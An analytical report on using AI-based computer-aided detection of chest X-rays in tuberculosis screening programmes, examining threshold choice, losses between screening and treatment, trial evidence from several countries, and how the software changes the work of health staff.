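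The main obstacle is that TB is rare. Where 0.5% of people have it, a programme would have to test the sputum of 20,000 people to find about 100 cases. If CAD flagged 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 82% to 95%. If it flagged 18 of 20, the interval would run from 68% to 99%. A programme that wanted a separate threshold for each X-ray machine, or for people with HIV, would need enough cases in every group. By the time it had them, the manufacturer might have released a new version of the software. CAD4TB is updated every year, according to Fehr and colleagues.

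Programmes also seldom test people with low scores, because CAD is meant to avoid those tests. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* covers 15,375 people in Uganda, of whom only 1,748 had a valid sputum result. For the main analysis, the researchers assumed that everyone with a qXR score below 0.1 would have tested negative.

Such assumptions can change the answer a great deal. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues tried several ways of handling untested people in the Lesotho survey in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated share of people with TB ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on the method. If the true figure was near the top of that range, most cases were among untested people, and a threshold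 based on the known cases could be badly wrong.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing either everyone below the threshold or a random sample of them. Testing a sample is cheaper but gives only a rough estimate. If a programme tests one in 20 of these people and finds two cases, its best estimate is that 40 people below the threshold have TB, but the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

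### The Manila project

The Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, described by Carnimeo and colleagues, used a simpler method to choose its threshold. In the first months of screening, before the project had CAD, its radiologists sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test because of their X-rays. The team ran those 641 X-rays through version 7 of CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have flagged as many people as the radiologists had, though not necessarily the same people. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases.

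The laboratory could run 30 tests a day for people flagged by CAD, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so CAD could flag at most about 35% of them. It flagged 37.5% of the first 88 people screened. After two weeks, the team raised the threshold to 28. The project also bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them.

With the threshold at 28, CAD flagged 32.6% of the next 7,994 people screened, and 392 of the 7,994 had TB, a yield of 4.9%. After nearly eight months, the team looked at how the cases were spread across the scores. Among people who gave sputum, 7 of the 473 who scored 28–31 had TB (1.5%), compared with 12 of the 347 who scored 32–35 (3.5%). A threshold of 32 would have saved 402 of the 2,218 tests done so far and missed 7 of the 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (26%). In July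 2023 the team raised the threshold to 32.

CAD then flagged 24.7% of 5,658 people, and the yield was 4.2%. Over the whole year the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases, an overall yield of 4.3%. (The published numbers for the three thresholds add up to only 13,740 people, which would make it 4.6%.)

The drop in yield from 4.9% to 4.2% is too large to be due to the new threshold alone. Missing 2% of cases would have lowered the yield only to about 4.8%. TB was probably less common among the people who came for screening after July, which is a reason not to judge a threshold by comparing yields before and after it changes.

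The Manila method kept testing within the laboratory's capacity, and the team learned from it that the manufacturer's threshold would have missed many people with TB. The team could also estimate well how many cases they would miss by raising the threshold from 28 to 32, because they had tested nearly everyone in that range. They could not tell whether 28 was already too high. About 10,700 people scored below the threshold in use at the time, and the team tested them only if they had symptoms or a radiologist disagreed with the software. If 0.5% of these people had TB, the project missed about 53 cases and found 92% of the total; if 2% had it, the project missed about 213 and found 75%.

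Of 53 people who scored 24–27 and gave sputum, one had TB, a rate close to that for scores of 28–31. There may therefore be more cases below 28, but a single case is weak evidence, and staff had picked at least some of these people for testing because of their symptoms. The sensitivities of 96% and 97% that Carnimeo and colleagues report for thresholds of 28 and 32 do not count any cases among people who were not tested.

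### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A programme could also use several thresholds at once. In Kenya, the threshold of 55 gave a sensitivity of 98–100% among people over 40 and people with past TB, but a specificity of only about 38–70%. Mungai and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the threshold to the person. A higher threshold for these groups would avoid many tests and, on those figures, miss few cases. Raising it carries a risk for people with past TB, though, because they are also more likely to have the disease now. Among those who gave sputum in the Kenyan survey, 7.3% of people with past TB had the disease again, compared with 2.8% of people without past TB.

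Worodria and colleagues compared seven products and found that accuracy varied by country and by group. Population-specific thresholds reduced the differences, except in people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people with past TB. Overlapping scores are a likely reason, at least for the last two groups. A separate threshold can correct for a group's scores being higher or lower than average, but it can't distinguish old scars from new disease when both get the same score.

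Even where separate thresholds work, the gain can be small. Chen and colleagues cite a Ugandan study in which thresholds tailored to age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Another option is to give the software more information. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* notes that CAD products calculate scores without the patient's age or history, which a human reader can often take into account. In one analysis of existing data, a formula that combined the CAD score with age, sex, HIV status and past TB raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity, but nobody has tested it with a fixed threshold on new patients.

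It may be better to rely less on the CAD score for some people. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing a new X-ray with older ones when someone has had TB before, because an unchanged scar is less worrying than a new shadow. For people with HIV who have TB symptoms or are seriously ill, WHO recommends an immediate molecular sputum test and urine test, and a low CAD score is no reason to withhold these tests.

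## Losses between the X-ray and treatment

A well-chosen threshold helps patients only if people come for the X-ray, and if those the software flags go on to give sputum, get a correct result and start treatment. A programme loses some people with TB at each step, so the number it treats is a product:

people treated = people with TB × share who attend × CAD sensitivity × share who give sputum × sensitivity of the sputum test × share who start treatment.

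Suppose 500 people with TB live in the area a programme covers. The table shows how many of them remain after each step. The shares for attendance, giving sputum and starting treatment come from TB TRIAGE+, the community trial that Reither and colleagues ran in South Africa and Lesotho. The 90% for CAD is the usual target, and the 80% for the sputum test comes from a survey in Lesotho.

| Step | Share who pass | People with TB remaining | Lost at this step |
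|---|---|---|---|
| Attend for an X-ray | 64% | 320 | 180 |
| CAD flags the X-ray | 90% | 288 | 32 |
| Give sputum | 98% | 282 | 6 |
| Sputum test is positive | 80% | 226 | 56 |
| Start treatment | 90% | 203 | 23 |

The programme treats about 203 of the 500, and the software misses 32 of the 297 who go untreated. Raising CAD sensitivity by five percentage points, to 95%, would add about 11 people to those treated, and software that never missed a case would add 23. Raising attendance by 16 points, to 80%, would add about 51 people, and raising it by only five points would still add 16.

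Losses at the other steps also reduce the benefit of better software. If everyone attended, gave sputum, got a correct result and started treatment, those five points of CAD sensitivity would lead to 25 more people being treated, instead of 11.

### How firm the figures are

The 80% for the sputum test is probably too high. *Policy and programmatic directions for the Lesotho tuberculosis programme* (Matji, Maama and colleagues, 2023) describes a national survey in which the laboratory tested one sputum sample per person with Xpert Ultra and cultured another. At least one test was positive in 180 people, and Xpert Ultra was positive in 144 of them (80%). But it found only 72 of the 108 people with a positive culture (67%). *Prevalence of bacteriologically confirmed pulmonary tuberculosis in South Africa, 2017–19* reports a similar figure, 144 of 220 (65%). With a sensitivity of 67%, the programme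 in the example would treat about 169 people.

The share of TB cases that a single Xpert test finds can be even lower when researchers also use more intensive testing. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* covers people who shared a household with a TB patient. A single routine Xpert test found only 7 of the 23 who had TB at the time, and more intensive sputum testing found the others. Twenty-three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and people screened because someone in their household is ill may have unusually early disease.

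CAD may also miss more than 10% of cases. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, most studies either included only people with symptoms or offered sputum tests to symptom-free people only if their X-ray looked suspicious. *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* (2026) cites a systematic review that put CAD's sensitivity at 62%, whether or not people had symptoms. At that sensitivity, the software would miss 122 of the 320 people who attended, and the programme would treat 140. Better software could then help much more than the table suggests, although non-attendance would still be the biggest loss.

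The share of diagnosed people who start treatment varies widely between programmes. *Evaluating the yield of systematic screening for tuberculosis among three priority groups* reports that 87% of people diagnosed through a door-to-door and community campaign in Ho Chi Minh City started treatment. In Mozambique, 14.6% of people dropped out between diagnosis and treatment, largely because they could not get a same-day result (*Gaps in HIV testing among people with presumptive TB in Mozambique*, 2025). *Challenges and Progress with Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2018) cites studies from Cameroon, Myanmar and South Africa in which 21–45% of patients with a positive Xpert result never started treatment. If 45% never started, the programme in the example would treat 124 people.

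### When one step affects another

The formula is exact if each share is measured among people with TB who reached that step. Programmes rarely have such figures. For example, they know what share of all adults attended, but have to assume that people with TB attended at the same rate.

One reason to doubt this is that only about 55% of the men in the TB TRIAGE+ households took part, compared with about 70% of the women. In the Lesotho survey, TB was 2.6 times as common in men, at 849 cases per 100,000 compared with 327 in women. If that ratio held in the trial's communities, only about 60% of people with TB attended, and the programme in the example would treat about 190 people instead of 203. But the adults who missed the trial were younger than those who took part, and Matji and colleagues found less TB among younger people, which may partly offset the effect of missing more men.

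CAD and the sputum test are also likely to miss some of the same people, because someone with early TB may have both a nearly normal X-ray and very few bacteria in their sputum. Suppose that, of 100 people with TB, CAD misses 10 and Xpert would miss 20. The programme finds 72 if the two tests fail independently, but 80 if Xpert would have missed all 10 people CAD missed. Multiplying the two sensitivities therefore tends to underestimate how many people a programme finds. The 80% from Lesotho already reflects some of this overlap, since the survey team took sputum mainly from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray.

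Symptoms can affect whether someone gives sputum. Vo, Codlin and colleagues (2026), in *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam*, analysed records of 1.4 million people who had an X-ray at a clinic or hospital. Radiologists read the images. Among people whose X-ray suggested TB, 81.2% of those with a cough had a molecular test, compared with 61.7% of those without symptoms. Symptom screening would have missed the people without symptoms, so the programme lost part of the benefit that X-rays could have added.

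A screening project in Nigeria had the opposite result. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* reports that staff obtained sputum from 96% of people flagged only by the software, but from 37% of those whose only reason for a test was a long-lasting cough. A programme can evidently get sputum from people who feel well, but the rate in one country does not reliably predict the rate in another.

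People who feel well may also be less willing to take months of drugs. *Yield of HIV-associated tuberculosis during intensified case finding in resource-limited settings*, an older review, cites surveys in India and Nepal in which people found by screening refused or abandoned treatment more often than patients who had sought care. In Viet Nam, however, 88.4% of symptom-free people with TB and an abnormal X-ray started treatment, close to the 90.4% among those with a cough.

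### TB TRIAGE+

Reither and colleagues designed TB TRIAGE+ to find out whether adding a cheap blood test to CAD would save money without missing cases. From September 2022 to September 2024, their teams visited randomly selected communities: three neighbourhoods in the South African municipality of Msunduzi and 182 villages in the Butha-Buthe district of Lesotho. Of the 32,083 adults in the households they listed, 11,623 (36%) did not enrol. Men made up 53% of this group, compared with 38% of the people in the final analysis. Nearly all of those who did not enrol were absent, and nobody who was present and eligible refused, which suggests that visiting at other times of day might increase enrolment more than persuasion would.

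After excluding 437 people, almost all because of technical problems with the X-ray, the researchers analysed 20,023 participants. Everyone went through two screening methods at the same visit:

- With CAD alone, anyone above a threshold intended to give about 90% sensitivity had an Xpert Ultra test.
- With CAD and the blood test, people with very high scores went straight to Xpert Ultra. Those with middling scores had a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, the sign of inflammation, and had Xpert Ultra only if the level was above 5 mg per litre. The lower limit for a middling score was set to give about 95% sensitivity.

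Statisticians call this a paired screen-positive design. It is paired because each person is screened by both methods, which are then compared on the same people, and screen-positive because only people flagged by at least one method get the confirmatory test. The trial needed far fewer participants than one that assigned whole villages to one method or the other.

Among participants with complete data, CAD alone found 69 cases and the combination found 60. Both methods found 56 of the same cases, for a total of 73. As a share of that total, the combination found 12.3 percentage points fewer cases than CAD alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 23.0), and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than 10 points. People with low scores had no sputum test, so 69 out of 73 is not CAD's sensitivity.

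CAD alone was also cheaper, at US$5,454 per case found compared with $7,486 for the combination. The combination saved about 1,700 Xpert tests but needed more than 6,600 blood tests, along with the equipment and staff to run them. Giving everyone an Xpert test would have found more cases, at an estimated $6,961 each.

The cost per case was as high as $5,454 mainly because TB was rare. Screening with CAD cost about $20 per person, but the teams had to screen about 280 people to find one case. The software flagged 4,491 people, and about 1.6% of them had confirmed TB. A programme with the same cost per person in an area with twice as much TB would spend roughly half as much per case, even if its software and staff were no better.

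Few people dropped out after the X-ray. Xpert results were missing for 114 of the 5,405 people who needed the test under either method. Of the 78 people diagnosed with TB at enrolment, including five excluded from the main comparison, 70 were on treatment at day 56. Of the other eight, four had been referred but had not started treatment, one had refused referral, and three had no recorded referral.

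Another 35 people had a less certain "trace" result, meaning that Xpert Ultra detected a barely measurable amount of the bacterium's genetic material. Of these, 28 were on treatment by day 56, including 21 who started after a second test came back positive. The study team also suspected TB in 102 people based on symptoms or X-rays, without a positive test. None of the 86 it reached at day 56 had started treatment. Reither and colleagues think poor record-keeping inflated the 102, so fewer than 86 people may have missed treatment they needed.

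### Why TB TRIAGE+ cannot show a benefit over usual care

The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, which led the trial, announced the results under the title *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026). The trial supports that claim if "effective" means finding cases and "economical" means cheaper than the other two ways of screening. It cannot show how much screening improved health, because it had no unscreened group.

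Measuring that gain requires a comparison with usual care. Without screening, some of the 70 people on treatment might have gone to a clinic with a cough a week later and started the same drugs, while others might have remained undiagnosed for a year or died. The screening achieved little if 60 of the 70 would have started treatment within a month anyway, and a lot if only ten would have, but the trial's count of people on treatment would be 70 in both cases.

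Reither and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's design also prevents them from comparing later health outcomes by group. Both methods flagged most of the people with TB, and these people received the same care afterwards. The limitation was reasonable in exchange for a smaller trial, since the researchers wanted to know which method found more cases and at what cost.

Cost per case found has the same weakness, because it counts cases that would soon have been diagnosed anyway. If these made up half the cases in TB TRIAGE+, the cost per extra case was nearly $11,000. The Blantyre trial had a usual-care group, so its researchers could estimate the cost of an extra year of healthy life instead.

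A national campaign in India suggests how large the gap can be between the number of cases a campaign finds and the number it adds. From December 2024, health workers in 455 districts screened people at high risk, using chest X-rays to look for TB without symptoms and molecular tests to confirm it. *100-day TB elimination campaign far from achieving main objective* (2025), an article in the blog Science Chronicle, compared reported cases across the country with the same period a year earlier. They had risen by 44,585, although the campaign counted more than 350,000 cases found. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because reporting can change from year to year for other reasons. But a campaign's own count includes any patients whom local clinics would have found shortly afterwards.

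### The Delhi programme

One of the largest recent CAD programmes ran in the slums of Delhi, where health workers held 3,566 screening camps between July 2025 and March 2026 in local venues such as schools and community halls. The researchers published their results in the Indian Journal of Tuberculosis in August 2026. *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, gives the main figures.

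| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had a chest X-ray | 168,568 | – |
| Flagged by Qure.ai's software | 18,377 | 10.9% |
| Completed a molecular test | 16,866 | 91.8% |
| Had confirmed TB | 877 | 5.2% |

The camps were for residents aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. The researchers credit on-the-spot sputum collection for the high share of people who completed testing. If TB was as common among the 1,511 flagged people without a test result as among those tested, the programme missed about 79 cases in that group.

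The programme probably missed far more cases by not reaching people. The 349 slum clusters have an estimated 1.83 million residents, including children, and about 9% of them had an X-ray. *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*, a page by The Union, the international lung-health organisation that helped to run the programme, puts TB prevalence in Delhi at 747 per 100,000. At that rate, about 13,700 residents of these clusters had TB, and the programme confirmed about 6% of them. This is a crude estimate, since TB may be more common in slums than elsewhere in the city, but no plausible change to the software would make up for a gap of that size.

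The Pioneer's report mentions no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 877 people would have been diagnosed at Delhi's clinics without the camps. It also doesn't give the number who started or completed treatment. The Union says the project linked the people it found to treatment, but doesn't say how many took it. The published figures also leave out any cases among the 150,191 people whom the software cleared.

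The Union is also running a randomised trial in three urban areas of Telangana, in southern India, with a combined population of 250,000. The trial will have three annual screening rounds, and researchers expect to finish recruiting by mid-2028. It compares CAD with cheap tests that staff can run near patients, to find the most cost-effective way to screen a whole population. Unless some areas go without screening, the trial will have the same limitation as TB TRIAGE+.

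### People flagged who do not have confirmed TB

In Delhi, 15,989 people gave sputum because CAD flagged their X-ray and had no TB confirmed. For most people in this position, the direct harm is probably limited to taking a sputum test and waiting anxiously for the result. But a negative result after a high CAD score does not show that someone is well, and some people with this combination do have TB.

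In the study of household contacts, the routine sputum test did not confirm TB in some of the people CAD flagged. Of these people, 30–35% had TB on more intensive testing or developed it later, and nearly all the others had had TB before. The share with TB would be lower in the general population, because these participants had been living with a TB patient. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, a review from October 2026, reports that a mobile screening programme in Nigeria found 11 more cases by rechecking people who had CAD4TB scores of 80 or more but a negative Xpert test.

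Ruperez and colleagues followed up 162 people with high scores and no confirmed TB. Of these, 64 (40%) had improved, with a clearly lower score and no TB symptoms. Another 70 (43%) had symptoms, a clearly higher score or a score that was still very high. Past TB could explain many of these 70, and a few had developed TB again, but nearly a quarter had neither. People with HIV were more likely to be among the 70. The true percentages could be higher or lower, because the researchers could not follow up about a third of the people they had hoped to see, some of whom may have died.

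A chest X-ray can also show diseases other than TB. When two radiologists looked at high-scoring X-rays from the same survey, the most common non-TB findings were fluid, thickening or calcium deposits around the lungs, followed by an enlarged heart. An enlarged heart was the most common finding in similar surveys in Malawi and Kenya. A high CAD score could therefore lead to a useful diagnosis of heart disease, but only if somebody looks at the image after the sputum test comes back negative and the patient can get treatment. A low score doesn't prompt anyone to look, so a programme that acts on TB scores alone could send someone home without telling them that their heart is visibly enlarged.

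TB TRIAGE+ used separate tests to look for other conditions. Its teams found high blood pressure in 2,365 participants and newly diagnosed HIV in 61. For many participants, these tests may have mattered more than the CAD score. If a study compared such visits with no visit, researchers could easily attribute health gains from these tests to the software.

The most serious harm is treating someone who doesn't have TB, which happens when the confirmatory test is wrong or a clinician relies on the X-ray. In the Lesotho survey, Xpert Ultra had a specificity of 99.3% in people who had never had TB and 97.3% in people with past or current TB. Of every 1,000 people without active TB in each group, it would wrongly diagnose about seven in the first and 27 in the second. CAD is also more likely to flag people with old scars, so it refers many of the people most likely to get a false positive on the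 sputum test.

Some of the people TB TRIAGE+ counted as cases may also have been false positives. The laboratory cultured sputum from 48 symptom-free participants with a positive or trace result, and 31 cultures were negative. A culture can miss early disease, so some of those 31 people may have had TB, but the negative results make the number who benefited from treatment less certain.

Treatment for TB usually lasts at least six months. *What if They Don't Have Tuberculosis?*, a paper on the harms of false-positive diagnoses, puts the risk of clinically relevant liver damage from the drugs at 1 in 50 or higher. Even when the drugs are free, patients lose wages and pay for transport, food and childcare. The paper cites an average cost of $248 per patient in low-income countries, including lost productivity. Patients may also face stigma or isolation from their families. Usually nobody discovers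 that the diagnosis was wrong.

A false diagnosis can also delay treatment for the person's actual illness. According to *Is Scale-Up Worth It?*, most economic analyses leave out this harm. They also tend to favour any test that gets more TB cases treated, because untreated TB is so costly compared with a course of drugs. The paper cites an argument from Rwanda that it would be cost-effective to treat 29 people without TB for every additional person with it, a ratio that many doctors and patients would probably reject.

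## How the software changes the work of health staff

In many clinics, a doctor decides whether to ask a patient with a flagged X-ray for sputum, and can overrule the software. The examples so far have assumed that staff ask everyone who is flagged. During a nine-month project in Vietnamese district health facilities, CAD flagged 2,105 X-rays that the doctors thought did not suggest TB, and none of those patients had a sputum test. Better software would not have helped them unless the doctors had also acted on its results.

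### Four ways to combine CAD and human readers

A programme can use CAD to replace the human reader, to clear normal X-rays before a person reads the rest, to read alongside a person, or to check a person's readings afterwards. It can also have a person check the software's readings. The arrangement largely determines what happens when the person and the software disagree.

| Arrangement | What a person reads | What happens when they disagree |
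|---|---|---|
| CAD replaces the reader | Nothing before the sputum test | The software decides, because nobody else has read the X-ray |
| CAD clears normal X-rays first | Only the X-rays CAD has not cleared | The software decides if it clears the X-ray, and the person decides otherwise |
| Both read every X-ray | Everything | Either flag leads to a sputum test, or the person decides |
| One checks the other afterwards | Everything or a sample | The checker can recall the patient, if staff can still find them |

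WHO's version of parallel reading sends people for testing if either the software's reading or the human reader's is abnormal, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023). WHO also describes a mixed arrangement in which a human reader checks all the X-rays that the software flags and perhaps 10% of those it clears, which gives the programme some idea of what the software is missing.

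Checking the software's results afterwards can create a lot of work for staff. In the pilot phase of a South African survey, described in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, staff used version 5 of CAD4TB to help decide on the spot who should give sputum, and a radiologist read the X-rays later. The software had flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays in which the radiologist saw abnormal lungs. By the time the radiologist had read them, 131 people with abnormal X-rays had gone home without giving sputum. Staff collected it from 109 of them at home but could not reach the other 22.

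### Why the accuracy of the pair has to be measured

Suppose CAD flags 90 of 100 people with TB and a doctor flags 80. They must have at least 70 people in common, and they could have as many as 80. The number flagged by at least one of them is

flagged by either = flagged by CAD + flagged by the doctor − flagged by both.

The pair therefore finds between 90 and 100 people if either flag leads to a sputum test, and between 70 and 80 if a test requires both flags. Where the number falls in each range depends on how often the two miss the same people, as with CAD and the sputum test.

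The range is even wider for false positives. If CAD and the doctor each flag 300 of 1,000 people without TB, testing everyone flagged by either leads to between 300 and 600 unnecessary tests, while testing only those flagged by both leads to between 0 and 300.

Even a study that measured the overlap might not predict how the pair would perform, because people may read differently when they can see the software's result. A high score might make a doctor look again and notice a faint shadow, while a low score might make the doctor less careful. If the doctor has the final say, the pair can also do worse than the software alone. In this example, a doctor who ignores CAD finds 80 people, although CAD would have found 90. Similarly, testing a chatbot alone does not show how well people will do with its help.

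### Parallel reading in Vietnamese district facilities

Innes and colleagues studied 24,945 X-rays taken between April and December 2022 at district facilities, five at first and eight by the end. The patients included people in hospital with lung disease, outpatients with respiratory symptoms, and older people and smokers with symptoms of TB. A doctor at the facility and version 3 of qXR both read every X-ray, with the qXR threshold set at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers called this parallel reading, but a doctor decided who had an Xpert test and could ignore the qXR result.

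The published figures for the three quarters add up as follows.

| Who flagged the X-ray | X-rays | Valid Xpert results | Confirmed TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,545 | 1,337 | 387 (28.9%) |
| Doctor only | 736 | 720 | 10 (1.4%) |
| CAD only | 2,105 | 0 | Unknown |

Neither flagged the other 20,559. Under WHO's version of parallel reading, all 4,386 people in the table would have gone for testing, about twice as many as did.

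Doctors found few extra cases by flagging people whom CAD had not. Staff used 720 tests on this group and needed 72 to find each case, compared with between three and four when the doctor and CAD both flagged someone. They would have found more cases by using those 720 tests on people whom only CAD had flagged if more than 1.4% of them had TB, which seems likely, although nobody checked.

If TB was as rare in the CAD-only group as in the doctor-only group, about 30 of its 2,105 people were missed cases. If it was as common as in the group that both flagged, about 610 were, which is more than the 397 cases the project found. The true number is probably well below 610, because the doctors may have had good reasons to dismiss many of the flags. Innes and colleagues mention that the software can mistake an object lying over the chest for a sign of TB. Testing a random sample of 200 people from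 the CAD-only group would have narrowed the range greatly.

The paper reports 47.3% agreement on X-rays suggestive of TB in the first three months, meaning that CAD flagged 227 of the 480 X-rays that the doctors flagged. CAD flagged 749 in total, so the doctors agreed with only 30% of its flags. Agreement on all X-rays was 86.7%, but it would have been 81% even if CAD and the doctors had each flagged the same number of X-rays at random, because both cleared most of them.

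By the last three months, CAD agreed with 76.1% of the doctors' flags, and the yield had risen from 858 to 2,112 confirmed cases per 100,000 X-rays. Innes and colleagues conclude that CAD helped the doctors to read X-rays better and find more TB, and that training increased agreement. The study had no comparison group, but its figures give some idea of where the increase came from. Nearly all the cases were in people whom both had flagged, and the yield in this group is the product of three numbers:

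- The share of X-rays that CAD flagged rose from 12.9% to 16.3%, a factor of 1.27.
- The share of those flags that the doctor shared and that led to a valid Xpert result rose from 27.5% to 42.8%, a factor of 1.56.
- The share of those results that were positive rose from 23.3% to 29.7%, a factor of 1.28.

Together these factors multiply the yield by about 2.5. The first probably reflects a change in the patients or X-ray machines, since the software and the threshold stayed the same while new facilities joined. The second is the best evidence that staff changed how they worked. But later patients may also have had more obvious disease, which a doctor would have flagged without help.

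The researchers could not tell whether or when the doctors looked at the CAD result. The doctors' agreement with the software could have risen because they learned to recognise TB or because they copied the software. If they copied it, the facility would have lost the independent opinion that parallel reading is supposed to provide.

### Clearing normal X-rays first

Innes and colleagues think the district doctors would probably have benefited more if CAD had read the X-rays first and the doctors had read only those it flagged. This was impractical because different people, in separate places, ordered the X-ray, read it and decided whether to test sputum.

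*An Effective Health System Approach to End TB* reports that from 2022, radiologists in Viet Nam's community screening campaigns read only the X-rays with a qXR score of at least 0.4. In Tien Giang province, the share of X-rays that readers judged suggestive of TB fell from 27% in 2020 to 17% in 2022, while the share of Xpert tests that were positive rose from 4% to 9%. If everyone with a suspicious X-ray was tested, the campaigns found about 1.1 cases per 100 X-rays in 2020 and 1.5 in 2022, with fewer tests per X-ray. The software may not explain all of this change, because the teams may have visited different communities in the two years, but there is no sign that using it caused the campaigns to miss more cases.

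When CAD clears X-rays first, a person with TB is sent for testing only if both the software and the reader flag their X-ray. The reader never sees the cases the software clears, so programmes need a low threshold for flagging. The software could still save readers a lot of work. Melendez and colleagues estimated from old X-rays that it could clear 56% of normal images while keeping 95% of the TB cases.

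A more recent estimate comes from the registration of EVALUATE, a Vietnamese trial (Freundeskreis Für Internationale Tuberkulosehilfe, *Evaluation of CAD-based Triage for CXR Interpretation During TB Screening*). In a re-analysis of earlier screening, using Lunit's INSIGHT CXR to clear normal X-rays reduced the radiologists' workload by 68.9% and the number of people sent for sputum tests by 30.1%, while TB detection fell by only 0.2%. Fewer people were sent for sputum tests because the software cleared many X-rays that a radiologist had called abnormal, and hardly any of the people with those X-rays had turned out to have TB.

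Such a re-analysis assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining X-rays in the same way. A radiologist who knows that the software has already removed the most clearly normal X-rays may be quicker to call the others abnormal, which would reduce the saving. Radiologists may also read better when they have fewer images. Since a normal X-ray usually takes less time to read than a difficult one, removing 69% of the images probably saves less than 69% of the time.

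EVALUATE was designed to measure what happens in practice. The organisers planned 80 community screening events in three southern provinces and randomly chose 40 to use CAD. At those 40, the software cleared X-rays with a score below 20, and the radiologist on site read the rest and made the final decision. At the other 40, the radiologist read every X-ray, as usual. The main outcome was the share of X-rays that the radiologist called abnormal. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 17.8% to 12.4%. With 12,000 people in each group, a fall of that size would mean about 650 fewer people sent for a sputum test.

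The registry lists the trial as completed, with 23,835 participants, but gives no results. Andrew Codlin, one of the trial's two contacts, was due in September 2026 to defend a thesis on AI-assisted TB screening in Viet Nam. The announcement, Karolinska Institutet's *Doctoral Thesis Defence*, gives no findings either.

When results appear, they should be much more informative about workload than about missed cases. The trial also compares the share of people diagnosed with TB, but if this is about 1%, each group will have only about 120 cases. Chance alone could easily produce a 20% difference between the groups. As in most programmes, the trial's plan did not include sputum tests for people with cleared X-rays, so the results cannot show how many cases both arrangements missed.

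### What staff said about workload and trust

In Tondo, CAD took over most of the decisions about who should give sputum. Radiologists had previously read every X-ray. With CAD, they read only those that scored above the threshold, and people with a low score and no symptoms went straight to the exit. For *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight of the project's managers and staff in early 2023, a few months after the change, and also spoke to local doctors, health officials and residents.

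All eight project staff said they could screen more people. They reported that results came back faster, the queue at the radiologist's station was shorter, and the software recorded data they used to enter by hand. The study did not measure the time saved. Faster reading also put more pressure on the laboratory, so the team raised its threshold, as Carnimeo and colleagues describe.

Some staff found it hard to give up the decision about testing because they sometimes disagreed with the CAD result for a patient. They still felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to be able to overrule the software, both when they suspected TB in someone with a low score and when they thought a flagged person was healthy. One staff member acknowledged that the extra tests would use up resources.

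Radiologists also had to write a report on every flagged X-ray, including those they considered normal. One admitted to sometimes ticking the finding the software suggested despite disagreeing with it. Using these reports to measure agreement between CAD and radiologists would therefore give a figure that was too high. The same could happen wherever staff feel they have to justify the software's decision.

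Others valued CAD as a second opinion. They were more confident when its result matched their own reading, and looked at the X-ray again when it did not. But CAD4TB's two outputs, a score and a heat map that colours the suspicious parts of the image, could be confusing. Two X-rays with scores of 94 and 95 could have very different heat maps, and the team had to remind staff that referrals depended on the score.

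*Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software for interpreting chest X-ray* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems from several countries. Some general practitioners liked the heat maps, while others struggled to make sense of a high TB score in a patient with a different condition, such as a collapsed lung. When a patient has a high score but a negative sputum test, a clinician may treat someone without TB by trusting the software too much, or dismiss a real case by trusting it too little.

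Patients in Tondo also misunderstood the software. One man thought the computer could detect all his diseases, and some people took a low score to mean they were healthy. Someone with a persistent cough may then put off seeing a doctor. Staff could reduce this risk by explaining what the score covers, though a faster process with fewer doctors leaves less opportunity to do so.

### Technical failures

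Software that runs on a remote server needs a fast, stable internet connection. Creswell and colleagues say that a breakdown can cause long delays, especially if no human reader is on site to take over. Software on a local computer avoids this problem, but it can fall behind when X-rays arrive too quickly. At several Vietnamese hospitals, qXR was incompatible with the image storage system, so staff had to transfer the files by hand. These problems are avoidable, since mobile units in Pakistan have used networked CAD for more than two million screenings.

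At a site in Maputo, Mozambique, 238 of 487 new patients with advanced HIV (49%) had an X-ray read by computer-aided detection software, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. The others had no X-ray or had one that the software did not process. If TB was equally common in both groups, software with 90% sensitivity would have flagged only 44% of the TB cases among the 487 patients, but an accuracy study that includes only X-rays with a valid score would still report 90% sensitivity.

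### What breast screening learned from CAD

Breast screening has much better evidence on how software and radiologists perform together. The United States approved CAD for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. In early studies, the software had marked cancers that radiologists had missed on old mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for CAD a few years later, and most American clinics adopted it.

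Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had started using computer-aided detection. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies per mammogram rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance.

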